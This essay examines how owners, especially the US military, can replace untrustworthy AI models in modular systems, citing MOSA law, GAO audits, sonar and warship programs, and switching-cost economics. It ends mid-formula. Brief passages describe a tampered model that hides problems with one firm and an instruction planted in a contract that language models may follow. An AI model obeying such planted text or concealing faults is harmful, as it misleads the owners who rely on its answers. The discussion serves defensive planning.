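# Modular Open Architectures as a Way to Replace Untrustworthy AI Components

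## What it takes to replace an AI component

A modular open architecture builds a technical system from separate parts, connected through interfaces that any supplier can build to, so that the owner can replace individual parts. In an AI system, this could let an owner who stops trusting a model remove it and keep everything else. Replaceable parts are now US military policy. In its artificial intelligence strategy of January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense is now called, demanded system architectures that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity". Its aim was to stay ahead of rivals rather than to remove untrustworthy models, but the same interfaces would serve both purposes.

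Suppose a city government runs a service that answers questions about its several thousand contracts. An employee asks which cleaning contracts allow a price rise this year. The service sends the question to a search index, a database of the contracts built for quick lookup, which returns the twenty passages that match best. The service then sends a language model the question, the passages and a prompt, which contains standing instructions (cite a clause number for every claim, state when the contracts don't settle the question). The model returns either a draft answer or a request to use a tool, such as a program that looks up the official inflation figure. If the model requests the tool, the service runs it and sends back the figure, and the model completes the draft. A human reviewer checks the cited clauses and releases or rejects the answer.

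Each of these is a component, meaning a part of a larger system with a defined job. The city's language model is a rented foundation model, a large model that a company has trained on broad data and sells for many different tasks. An interface is the agreed form in which two components exchange data and commands. For example, the service sends the index a question, and the index returns a list of passages with document numbers. An interface is an open standard when any supplier may read its specification and build to it. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) recommends ordinary web requests together with OpenAPI, a public format for describing what a service accepts and returns. Modularity is the degree to which an engineer can change one component without changing the rest.

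The surrounding software is everything built around the model (prompts, index, tools, memory, data pipelines, checks), and most of the city's own work went into it. It is harder to reuse with a new model than it looks, because an interface specifies the form of an exchange but not its content. For example, two models may accept exactly the same request, but one cites "cl. 14(b)" and the other "Clause 14, paragraph b". If the program that looks up clauses for the reviewer recognizes only the shorter form, switching to the second model breaks the service even though the interface is the same.

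Many owners of such systems put a gateway between the application and the models. This software passes requests to any of several models through one common interface. Bright and colleagues describe the two design patterns it uses. An adapter converts one supplier's interface into the common one, and a facade puts a single simple interface in front of a complicated one. The city can then switch suppliers by changing a setting, but it must also trust the gateway, which every contract passes through.

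### Modular and open

A system can have well-defined internal interfaces that only its builder can use. If the city bought the whole service from one company, that company's engineers may be able to replace the language model in an afternoon, because they designed the interfaces and hold the documentation. The city cannot replace the model itself and has to ask the company to do it, which is a problem if the city no longer trusts the company.

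The Department of War's strategy requires program managers who buy AI to make suppliers expose their interfaces, with documentation "sufficient for third-party integration without prime contractor support" (the prime contractor is the company with overall responsibility for a system). This gives a usable test of openness, which is whether another company could do the integration if the prime contractor refused to help. The policy is called the modular open systems approach, or MOSA, and Congress has defined it in law. Defense One (2026) reported that people in the field generally regard the move to open architectures as good for startups.

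Making one part of a system open does not remove dependence on suppliers in the other parts. Bright and colleagues list four places where this dependence builds up: the platform on which a model runs, the data formats, the model itself, and the expertise of the staff. They also recommend ONNX, an open file format that lets engineers move a model from one company's software to another's. ONNX helps an owner who wants to keep the model and change platforms, but it does little for one who wants to replace the model, because the substitute will behave differently whatever its file format.

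### Why an owner may want a model gone

The most obvious reason to replace a component is bad behavior. Suppose the city's reviewers notice that the model sometimes cites a clause that does not exist. Replacing the model fixes this if the fault lies in the model and the substitute does not share it. Neither is certain. The index may hold superseded versions of the contracts, in which case a new model will cite the same missing clauses.

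Tampering is different because it is deliberate, and the intruder may have changed more than one thing. An intruder might have altered the model so that it never reports problems in contracts with one firm. Replacing it with a model from a sound source fixes that. But the intruder might instead have planted a sentence in a contract, worded so that language models tend to follow it as an instruction. That sentence stays in the index, where the replacement model will read it too.

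A supplier may also retire the model, go bankrupt or drop the customer. Nothing is wrong with the model's answers in these cases, and replacing the model solves the problem almost completely, provided that the substitute is ready by the time the supplier cuts off access to the old one.

Finally, user and supplier may disagree about permitted uses. The city might want to compile files on the private lives of contractors' owners, which the supplier's terms forbid. In the dispute that led the US military to remove Anthropic's model Claude in 2026, the company objected partly to domestic mass surveillance, according to Congressman Ted Lieu, quoted in Common Dreams. Switching to a supplier with looser terms would solve the city's problem, but it wouldn't settle whether compiling the files is a good idea, and the people in them would lose a protection.

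The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, addresses several of these concerns together. In it, President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He ordered national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The order covers tampering and withdrawal, and it also affects permitted uses where a supplier could enforce its terms by cutting off service. Agencies are to carry it out through "contractual clauses or other means" and through purchasing rules that bring in models from several vendors quickly. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum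 Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), read this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. In January, the Department of War had already ordered that its AI contracts include "any lawful use" language.

Contract clauses can forbid a supplier to switch a model off, but they cannot fix a bad model, and they offer little protection if the supplier goes bankrupt. Agency heads may keep an offending supplier under a waiver for up to a year where national security requires it, which at least allows for a substitute taking time.

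### The steps, and how long they take

Replacement has five steps. Somebody must find the faulty part, disconnect it, connect a substitute, revalidate the system and retrain the users.

Finding the component to replace is easy when its supplier announces a withdrawal, but it can be very hard when the system's answers merely get worse. Records of each component's output help. In its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organizations to monitor the components of an AI system in operation as well as the system as a whole. An owner who has logged only final answers has to start by rerunning old questions through each component.

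To disconnect a model, the owner stops sending it requests, cancels the access keys and checks whether other applications rely on it. The owner also needs a way to carry on in the meantime, which for the city may mean having clerks read contracts.

Open interfaces and gateways make it easier to connect a substitute, but they mostly don't help with revalidation, which means testing and approving the system again after a component has changed. Good scores for the new model by itself are not enough, because two parts that each work can still fail together, as the trouble with clause numbers shows. NIST's description of testing at deployment accordingly covers system integration and recalibration as well as the model. In the Senate, Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a similar duty for military AI in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. After initial operational testing,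 further changes to a system would undergo appropriate tests to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. However, the bill would treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as already verified. Whether a system with a new model inside needs its own verification would then depend on whether officials regard it as a similar variant or as a new system.

Replacing an AI component requires retraining its users, which probably gets treated as an afterthought. Bright and colleagues point out that people grow familiar with the "quirks" of a particular model, and that their sense of how often it makes things up does not carry over easily to another. The city's reviewer has learned that the old model muddles dates, so she checks dates. If the new model gets dates right but muddles company names, she will be checking for the wrong errors.

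Replacement time is the time from the decision to remove a component until the system works again with an approved substitute. The clock starts when the owner decides that the offending part must go, even if nobody yet knows which part that is. When the steps follow one another, replacement time is their sum:

*T* = *t*(find) + *t*(disconnect) + *t*(connect) + *t*(revalidate) + *t*(retrain)

With invented figures for the city's service, the sum might look like this.

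| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Find the faulty part | 2 weeks |
| Disconnect it | 1 day |
| Connect a substitute through the gateway | 1 hour |
| Revalidate | 3 months (13 weeks) |
| Retrain the reviewers | 2 weeks |
| Total | a little over 17 weeks |

The hour of connecting is less than a twentieth of one percent of the total, so even a perfect interface would save the city only one hour. Training the reviewers during the last two weeks of testing would save more, cutting the total to about 15 weeks. If the city has already tested and approved a second model, it avoids the three-month wait and needs only about four weeks. But it has to do that work in advance and test the second model again whenever the prompts or tools change, even though it may never use that model.

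Replacement time also differs from time out of service. When a supplier gives six months' notice, the old model can keep working while the city tests its successor, and employees may notice nothing. A model that someone has tampered with must be removed immediately, and the clerks then have to read contracts themselves for four months.

Under its strategy, the Department of War wants the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and it makes this a primary criterion for buying models. A system that needs three months of revalidation cannot meet that target unless testing starts earlier, goes faster or covers less. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and it sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect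 alignment". Frequent updates do have some benefit, since staff who replace models every month will be practiced at it when they need to remove one quickly. But revalidation is how an owner finds out whether the new model deserves more trust than the old one, so an owner who replaces a model out of distrust has the least reason to cut it short.

### What official rules already require

Two official texts come close to requiring that an owner be able to do all this. The Department of Defense adopted a set of AI ethics principles in February 2020. Under the "governable" principle, the department will build AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. Under MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, organizations should have working mechanisms, and people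 who know they are responsible, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results do not fit their intended use.

The governable principle calls for an off switch but not for a substitute. NIST's framework goes a little further with "supersede", although its companion guide, the Playbook, explains the word as "bypassing", according to the copy in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*. The Playbook also extends the advice from whole systems to their components, according to extracts in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. Neither the principle nor the NIST provision sets a time limit. Both depend on how a system behaves, so neither covers a model that behaves well but whose supplier is about to disappear.

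The NIST framework remains in use while NIST revises it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. MANAGE 2.4 covers none of those subjects, but NIST has not released the new text, and it plans to update the Playbook, including its *Manage* chapter, only after releasing it.

The governable principle is also still in force, though policy now supports it less. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, records that the department reaffirmed its principles in 2021. It describes "Responsible AI", the department's program for trustworthy systems, as the approach that puts those principles into effect. The January 2026 strategy neither repeals nor mentions the principles, but it orders the department's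 AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new priorities.

The Pentagon applies its written requirements unevenly. The GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Three of the projects involved weapons, for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Four respondents knew of no requirements for their project that matched the Responsible AI tenets (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*), and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. The sample is small, since the department had counted 378 projects by February, but an off switch for unintended behavior is of little use if nobody is monitoring the system. The office responsible for oversight had filled three of its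 ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

Congress may turn the principle into law. The Coons-Reed bill would require the military to keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended or illegal behavior. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put largely the same language into its draft of the annual defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft assigns the testing to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, a bad sign for testing, the longest step in the table.

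## How modular weapon systems have fared in the United States

The US military began encouraging open interfaces in weapon electronics about thirty years ago, so its programs show what happens when a large organization tries to build systems from replaceable parts. According to the GAO audit *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (January 2025), three decades of laws and policies had yet to lead to consistent use of the approach.

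### What the law requires

Congress wrote MOSA into law in December 2016. Section 4401 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires major defense acquisition programs, the military's largest purchases, to use the approach "to the maximum extent practicable" if they entered development after January 1, 2019. In 2021 Congress extended the requirement to all other defense acquisition programs. The stated purposes are incremental development, competition, innovation and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together); they do not include replacing untrusted components.

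The Code distinguishes a platform, such as an aircraft or a ship, from its major system components, which can be hardware, software or both. These include any large subsystem that is likely to change as technology or threats evolve, or that the program expects to replace. A radar, an engine and target-recognition software could all qualify. The military must be able to add, remove or replace these components throughout the platform's life.

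Programs can satisfy the interface requirement by following a widely supported standard where a suitable one exists. Otherwise the contractor must deliver a machine-readable description of how values pass between components, along with documentation that explains what each field in the interface is for. In the city's contract service, engineers would have learned from good documentation of this kind that the program for looking up clauses expects the format "cl. 14(b)", but not how often a new model cites the wrong clause.

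The 2021 law also ordered trials of a translation tool from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. The tool is a programming language for converting the fields of one interface into those of another, which is also what the adapter in the city's gateway does. The law required at least three demonstrations linking weapons, sensors and command systems that had previously been incompatible. Officials then had to judge whether the translation reduced performance too much, and whether it made common standards unnecessary.

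Before a major program may begin system development, the official in charge must determine in writing that the program has clearly defined interfaces and that the government has arranged to obtain the intellectual property rights it needs. Under Section 4402 of the U.S. Code, the official may instead determine that a modular approach "is not practicable". The chapter does not define "practicable", so the decision depends heavily on the official's judgment.

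Until December 2025, the military departments had to make interfaces incorporate widely supported standards as far as possible. Congress then changed the requirement. Under section 4403 of the U.S. Code, the departments must now define the interfaces adequately and obtain the documentation that a third party needs to integrate its own modules. The Department of War's AI strategy, which followed three weeks later, set much the same requirement. The new rule is probably easier to meet, and it directly addresses whether a rival company can connect a replacement. But if only one weapon uses a particular interface, no ready-made components will exist for it, and a company that wants to supply a substitute may first have to build one.

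### Rights to interface data

Documentation helps a new supplier only if the government may pass it on. The U.S. Code gives the government "government purpose rights" in data about a modular interface, even one that a contractor developed entirely with its own money. The government can use the data in any activity to which it is a party, including a competition to supply a replacement, but not for commercial purposes. If the contractor paid the full cost of developing the interface, the department must negotiate reasonable compensation, and the Secretary may agree to different rights if that would better serve the country.

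These rights cover how a component connects to the rest of the system, but not what is inside it. An agency could use them to give a rival company what it needs to connect a different AI model, but not to claim the old model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behavior. Without the weights, the agency's engineers can do little to find out what went wrong inside the model. The law therefore helps an agency more with replacing a component than with diagnosing it.

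Program offices also need regulations to put the statute into contracts, and these have come very slowly. Congress called for them in laws from 2011, 2016 and 2021. Officials began work in 2012, later merged everything into a single rule, and agreed with industry to a three-year freeze on many data-rights cases. In October 2024 they expected a draft by February 2025. GAO found that the department takes less than two years on average to turn an acquisition law into a final rule, though rules on intellectual property often take longer. Industry groups objected that the department was demanding more data rights than it needed.

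The delay affects AI too. The department's instruction on buying software already requires a MOSA, so programs that buy AI under that instruction must use one. But the detailed rules on delivering interfaces are for weapon systems. Under the 2021 law, the department may extend them to business and cybersecurity software, but only within two years of issuing the weapon rules.

Congress considered strengthening government data rights and adding a right to repair in the defense act for 2026, but dropped both during negotiation, according to Field (2025) in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act's ...* reports that manufacturers had warned they could lose intellectual property. In their joint explanation, lawmakers blamed the Defense Department rather than the law for its problems with technical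 data, citing poor planning early in a purchase and, sometimes, failure to inspect and manage data it had already negotiated for. The act requires the department to track the repair and maintenance data for its largest systems, and to ask contractors for options where it finds gaps. Congress may revisit the issue, since the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027*, the chairman's draft of the next defense bill, has a section on MOSA and changes to technical data rights.

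### GAO's audit of twenty programs

For its 2025 audit, GAO chose 20 programs that started after the 2016 law. Nine were major programs that had entered development since January 2019. The other eleven used the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for producing a prototype or fielding a system within five years. For this group, GAO took up to three of the newest programs from each service. It left out highly classified programs and those in litigation. Recent programs had the best chance of following the law, so the results probably overstate how well the military as a whole complies.

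Fourteen of the programs reported using a MOSA to at least some extent, including five of the nine major ones and nine of the eleven on the fast track. GAO did not check whether the designs complied, and the programs meant different things by the term. The Army made the quality of the modular design a criterion for choosing the builder of its Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a tilt-rotor. An Army engine program focused on the interface between the engine and the airframe, so that the engine would fit aircraft from different companies. The Space Force gave its new satellites common communication interfaces, so that new companies could compete each time it replaces part of the constellation.

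The six programs without a MOSA were two upgrades of the B-52 bomber, three missiles and a weather satellite. Their officials mostly cited cost and schedule as the reasons. The B-52 radar program had planned a modular design that would accept new technology beyond 2050. It was then ordered to use an existing radar, which it estimated would cost $40 million to $60 million to make modular. It dropped the idea, partly to deliver on time, but still fell ten months behind schedule because of test failures and other problems. The Navy's hypersonic missile program had an urgent deadline and had inherited a flight vehicle with a closed design. A 2023 department survey found more broadly that adding a MOSA to an existing system is expensive, because the program has to rework the design and buy the data rights.

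The weather satellite program has the best reason for not using a modular design. The Space Force plans to launch only two of the satellites, and its officials decided that upgrading them in orbit would cost too much. But the Pentagon's engineering office pointed out that other satellite programs could have reused the components.

Two of the missile programs build on the same Navy weapon but took different approaches to MOSA. The Navy's program for an extended-range version decided that a MOSA was not practicable. Its officials said they lacked the money, and they could not recall whether anybody had made a business case. The Air Force is adapting the missile to fit inside the F-35A. Its program office first proposed repackaging the existing parts, but the service's acquisition leaders refused and required an open weapon architecture with the necessary data rights. Air Force officials expect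 this to take more time and money now but save much more of both later. If they are right, the Navy's first big upgrade will take longer and cost more than it would have with a MOSA.

None of the 20 programs could document a formal comparison of costs and benefits. When GAO asked the department for such analyses, officials produced two, a consultant's study that nobody had validated and an analysis from a graduate program. Looking only at development costs biases program offices against modular design, because most of the extra cost of modularity comes during development, while most of the potential savings come from operation and support, which account for about 70 percent of a weapon's lifetime cost. The department's cost analysts told GAO that open systems had saved money on the P-8A patrol aircraft and on submarine combat systems, but the claim that modularity pays for itself still rests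 largely on expected savings.

Many of the 14 programs had not planned their modules properly either. Only four named the minimum set of major components in their requests for proposals, which describe to bidders what they would have to build. The acquisition strategy for the Navy's Constellation-class frigate described general principles but did not list the components. If a program does not define a component's boundary at the start, it has to redesign the system later to make that component replaceable, or give up on replacing it separately.

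In its 2023 annual assessment of weapon programs, GAO found that programs with a MOSA did not consistently plan to verify it before key points such as the start of production. After production starts, fixing an interface that turns out to be closed means changing systems already built. Early verification matters even more for an owner who may have to remove a component quickly. The only convincing way to prove that a part can be replaced is to swap it for another and run the system, and this should be done before anything goes wrong.

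Coordination between programs was also weak. Only two of nine offices that oversee groups of programs had a formal process for finding parts or interfaces that several programs could share. The Army's aviation office has a board that meets monthly to look for such parts and interfaces. Sharing a component saves money, and one approved substitute could serve many aircraft, but if the military stopped trusting the component, it would have to deal with all of those aircraft at once.

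Programs also lacked money and expertise. Many open standards come from industry consortia that charge license fees, which small programs have the most trouble affording, and no military department had a process for buying licenses centrally. The Air Force's main acquisition command asked for money to hire MOSA specialists, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense denied the request.

Open interfaces also carry a security risk. Program officials told GAO that publicly available interfaces may help adversaries find and exploit weaknesses. An attacker can learn from a specification what messages a component accepts, just as a competitor can. GAO reported the concern without giving an example of an attack, and advised more planning for cybersecurity. In December 2024, Congress nonetheless directed the Secretary of Defense to make the department's MOSA standards public within a year. The Secretary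 may withhold standards for a specific contract if a service's acquisition chief asks.

The department accepted all 14 of GAO's recommendations. By August 2026, GAO had closed three as implemented, and the other 11 remained open.

| What GAO recommended | Department-wide | Air Force | Army | Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method for comparing costs and benefits | Open | – | – | – |
| Checks that planning documents cover MOSA | – | Open | Closed | Open |
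| A formal process for coordinating programs | – | Open | Open | Open |
| An estimate of the resources needed | – | Open | Open | Open |
| Policy for fast-track programs | Open | – | – | – |
| Complete guidance on MOSA | Closed | Open | – | Closed |

All three closed items concern guidebooks. The Air Force and the Army expect to finish most of their remaining work by March 2027. The Navy has set up a working group and is developing scorecards, but it has no dedicated funding for the effort.

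The two open items for the department as a whole look less likely to close. In June 2026 a representative told GAO that the department was not pursuing methods for estimating the cost of a MOSA and would focus on making programs put one at the core of their contract solicitations. GAO objected that this does not ensure that a program understands the costs and benefits for its own system. The department also planned to move away from setting MOSA requirements in policy. Instead, its acquisition leaders would make clear that they expect every program to have a MOSA, and specialists would work out the details.

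The department's view has some merit. The Air Force missile got its open architecture because senior officials insisted, while the Navy missile program was legally required to use one and avoided doing so. But officials leave, and a program that skips modularity to save money this year will have no analysis of what it gave up.

### Submarine sonar

A submarine's sonar picks up sound through arrays of sensors on the hull and on a cable towed behind. Computers process the signals and display the results to operators, who decide whether a faint trace is another submarine. In the 1990s the US Navy lost its acoustic superiority and had little money to regain it, according to a University of Maryland case study (2013). The Navy responded with a program called Acoustic Rapid COTS (commercial off-the-shelf) Insertion, which kept the sensors and replaced the central processors behind them with commercial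 computers and new software.

*Changes in Submarine Sonar* (Johnson, 2022) reproduces the program's objectives, which included an open system, quicker upgrades and a better return on development money. The improvements also had to work on three existing classes of submarine. An expert panel had advised the Navy to put a few prototypes on submarines already on forward deployment and have their crews help test and improve the prototypes.

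The Navy upgrades the computers and the software separately. Hardware upgrades are called technology insertions, and software upgrades are called advanced processor builds, which are numbered by year (build 13 is the 2013 version). In principle, this lets the Navy install a better detection algorithm without buying new computers. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin prepares to upgrade Navy submarine sonar* reported a $130.8 million engineering contract for insertions 18 to 20, which were to keep the fleet up to date through 2020.

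The program has many admirers. A National Research Council committee wrote in *An Assessment of Undersea Weapons Science and Technology* (2000) that it was impressed by the change in process. The University of Maryland's study says the program significantly improved performance and lowered costs, though it draws partly on an interview with staff of Lockheed Martin, the contractor.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which now faces a two-thirds budget cut, was more critical. Its testers examined build 04 between November 2006 and June 2007. They judged its under-ice navigation sonar effective, but found significant deficiencies in reliability, maintenance, crew training and documentation. DOT&E reported that the upgrade cycle was so fast that the Navy was deploying builds without adequate testing. The Navy deployed the first submarine with build 06 in June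 2008, during a test that ran from March to December. DOT&E accepted that the sonar was better than its predecessors, but found too little data to conclude that the regular software upgrades improved it further.

Better evidence came in fiscal year 2017, when testers compared builds 11 and 13 in a laboratory by presenting operators with acoustic data from submarines. According to DOT&E, early analysis showed faster detection and classification with build 13. Testers also took that build, by then about four years old, to sea to search for a US submarine playing an advanced enemy. Operational testing of builds 17 and 19 began only in 2022. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* records that the Navy completed part of a laboratory test that year but no testing at sea and no evaluation against cyberattack, because it had not made submarines available in time.

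Of the five steps of replacement, the open architecture sped up connecting a new component but did little to speed up revalidating the system. The Navy coped by deploying first and testing afterwards. That risk is defensible for an upgrade, when the Navy trusts the supplier and has good reason to think the new software is at least as good as the old.

### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Navy took modularity much further with the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for waters near the coast. The basic ship, or seaframe, carries one of three mission packages, for hunting mines, hunting submarines or fighting small boats. The Navy intended to swap the packages in port as its needs changed. In 2010 it planned to spend about $28 billion on 55 ships and at least 64 packages, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2010).

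A later comparison by GAO shows how far the program fell short.

| | Early plan | Later program |
|---|---|---|
| Seaframes | 55 at $220 million each | 40 at $478 million each |
| First ship ready for service | 2007 | 2013, with partial capability |
| Mission packages ready | All three by 2010 | One in 2015, two more planned by 2020 |

Multiplied out, the first row shows that the Navy went from 55 seaframes for about $12.1 billion to 40 for about $19.1 billion, excluding mission packages. Modularity does not deserve all the blame, because GAO also recorded considerable design changes to the seaframes that continued through early construction, and such changes can also affect conventional ships. The late packages are more clearly a problem with modularity, because a ship that relies on exchangeable packages is of little use for a mission whose package does not exist.

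The Navy's target for a swap was 96 hours. Defense Daily reported that Vice Admiral Thomas Copeman, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said a fully equipped port could meet that target, but that war games had shown a swap could take longer without the right logistics in place. No measured time for a swap between real missions seems to be public. The 96 hours would cover only the work in port, not the trip there. gCaptain's *Unreleased GAO Report Deals Latest Blow to Troubled LCS Program* reported that other Navy officials questioned whether returning to port for a swap was practical at all. Part of the crew also has to change, since typically 15 of a planned 78 came with the mission package.

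By 2017 the Navy had largely given up on swapping mission packages on its Littoral Combat Ships. Under its plans at the time, a change of package "might not happen very frequently, or at all" for a given ship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) Program* (2017).

One benefit of modularity was that the USS Freedom could deploy for ten months with the package for fighting small boats while the Navy was still working on the other two. But mechanical problems kept the ship in port more than planned, and GAO noted that the Navy learned nothing from the voyage about operating with the other packages. Five years after the Navy's plans changed, GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) found that the Navy had still not shown that the ships could perform their intended missions, and that work on mine hunting was behind schedule.

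The ship was also only partly open. GAO found that the Navy lacks the manufacturers' technical data it needs to maintain many of the ship's systems. The manufacturers have to help with the work or do it themselves, which can make repairs take longer.

The sonar program fared better than the Littoral Combat Ship largely because it had an easier job. A new sonar build does the same work as the old one, with the same sensors and mostly the same operators, and the Navy always had a successor in development. On the Littoral Combat Ship, each package did a different job with different equipment and specialists, and two of the three packages were not ready. Replacing one language model with another is closer to the sonar case, as long as somebody has paid for the successor in advance.

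### Removing a part out of distrust

Neither GAO's audit nor the accounts of the sonar and the Littoral Combat Ship describe a program removing a module because officials no longer trusted it. Officials wanted faster upgrades, lower costs and more competition, and judged the programs by those measures. Removals for security reasons may well have happened in secret, and GAO's audit would have missed any in highly classified programs, which it left out of its sample. But the public record of MOSA does not show that it works for replacing untrusted modules.

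In defense law, the closest analogy to an untrustworthy AI component is a part from a country that Congress distrusts. The 2026 defense act restricts several products from such countries, including computer displays, batteries and certain laser sensors, as Field describes. Contractors sometimes discover a forbidden part in a product they are about to deliver. If they report it promptly, they may get an interim waiver to deliver the product with the part still inside, provided that officials determine that it poses no security, safety or flight risk, according to Briefing Papers. Such a waiver is reasonable for a battery from a restricted country, but it would be a poor model for a compromised AI component, because most of the difficulty is in determining whether the component poses a risk.

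The same act tries to speed up the approval of substitutes by requiring each military department to set up panels that decide within 14 days on requests to approve new sources for certain critical parts. So short a deadline is conceivable because engineers can measure a replacement casting against a drawing. No comparable drawing exists for a language model, so a panel would have to rely on whatever tests somebody had already run. In certain multiyear contracts, however, the department must brief Congress on upgraded components, with a plan for testing them, at least 180 days before they go into the product. The AI strategy allows 30 days between a model's public release and its arrival with users.

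Upgrading a component is also easier than removing a distrusted one because a supplier delivering its own next version wants the change to succeed. The military may get no help with the handover from a supplier it wants to remove. Rights to the interface data matter most then, but the government has to obtain them years earlier, while relations are still good.

The laboratory comparison of sonar builds is probably the most useful thing an AI owner could borrow from these programs. The city could compare models for its contract service in the same way, by giving its reviewers answers from the old and new models to the same questions and measuring how quickly and accurately they work with each. This would show whether the new model is better at the job, but not whether it is trustworthy. For example, sonar software that an enemy had tampered with could detect most submarines faster than the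 previous version and still ignore one class.

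## What it costs to leave a supplier, and the removal of Huawei from phone networks

The Navy could move to each new sonar build because it had already paid for that build. An AI buyer with a single supplier has to find, test and connect another before it can switch. The switching cost is everything a user must spend or lose to move from one supplier to another. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a user with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

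*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) traces switching costs to investments that fit only the current supplier, which the buyer must make again for the next one. These may be in equipment, in setting up a relationship or in learning to use a product. The city with the contract service has made several. Its engineers wrote the prompts around how one model behaved, spent three months testing it, and taught the reviewers which errors to expect.

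A buyer pays some of these costs every time it changes supplier, such as the cost of returning rented equipment. Learning costs are lower when it goes back to a supplier it already knows, because it doesn't have to learn everything again. Most of the city's costs are learning costs, so it could prepare by getting to know a second model early, though that knowledge goes out of date as suppliers replace their models.

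### Bargains first, premiums later

Suppose two suppliers could each provide the city's model at a cost of $100,000 a year. Switching suppliers would cost the city $30,000, and neither supplier can commit today to next year's price. In the second year, the supplier that lost the contract offers its service at cost. Switching to it would cost the city $130,000 in total, so the present supplier can charge just under $130,000 and keep the contract. Both suppliers expect this extra $30,000 when they first compete, and each is willing to give up that much to win. The first-year price therefore falls to $70,000.

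In general, if serving the customer costs *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and the switching cost is *s*, the prices are:

*p*₁ = *c*₁ − *s*  and  *p*₂ = *c*₂ + *s*

The two prices add up to *c*₁ + *c*₂, so the city pays $200,000 over the two years, the same as if moving were free. The suppliers consider the second year when they set the first year's price, so the city gets the early discount even if its officials never think that far ahead.

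This result depends on generous assumptions. A city that can vary how much it uses the model will use too much in the cheap year and too little in the expensive one. A supplier that must charge old and new customers the same price will compromise between exploiting the old ones and attracting new ones. Competition for new customers may also not force suppliers to pass on all their later profit. Farrell and Klemperer think that, on balance, switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them, and that companies probably make their products incompatible too often.

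Government agencies have behaved much as the theory predicts. Farrell and Klemperer cite Shane Greenstein's study of federal mainframe purchases in the 1970s, which found that agencies tended to buy again from their existing supplier, even after he allowed for other reasons it might have suited them. Bright and colleagues, citing GAO, report that in 2021 the Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google Workspace would have cost, because it expected switching to cost even more.

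### When distrust makes leaving pay

Now suppose that, as the second year begins, the city's reviewers suspect the model of favoring one contractor. They estimate a 2 percent chance per year of a $500,000 loss, or an expected harm of $10,000. Staying at the old price would cost the city $140,000, including the expected harm, while leaving would cost $130,000. But the supplier can make staying cheaper again by cutting its price to just under $120,000. It can offset greater expected harm with larger price cuts until the harm reaches $30,000, when its price will have fallen to its cost. So if only one year remains, leaving is sure to be cheaper only when the expected harm exceeds the $30,000 switching cost.

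This kind of discount pays the city to live with the risk but does not repair the model. Some of the harm may fall on rival contractors, who get no discount.

With more years ahead, the same switching cost buys more protection. Let *N* be the number of years the city will still need the service, *h* the expected harm per year, and *r* the share of that harm that the replacement would remove. If both suppliers are willing to sell at cost, leaving pays when

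*N* × *r* × *h* > *s*

With three years left and a replacement that removes all the harm, the city should leave once the expected harm exceeds $10,000 a year. If the replacement shares some of the old model's fault and removes only half the harm, the threshold doubles to $20,000. The yearly harm, *h*, is the hardest figure to estimate. The city can get a quote for testing a new model, but if someone has tampered with the old one, the city's engineers may not know how often it misbehaves.

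### What the right to replace one part is worth

So far, the city has replaced a model only to escape harm. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, then at Harvard Business School, studied the more ordinary case of replacing a part in the hope of getting a better one. Their book *Design Rules* (2000) treats a replaceable module as an option, which is a right without an obligation. The owner can try a new version and keep the old one if the new one is worse. The owner therefore risks only the money spent on the attempt but can gain a great deal, so the option is worth more when results are more uncertain.

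Their formula for the net option value of one module is:

*V* = *σ*√*n* · *Q*(*k*) − *C*(*n*) · *k* − *Z*

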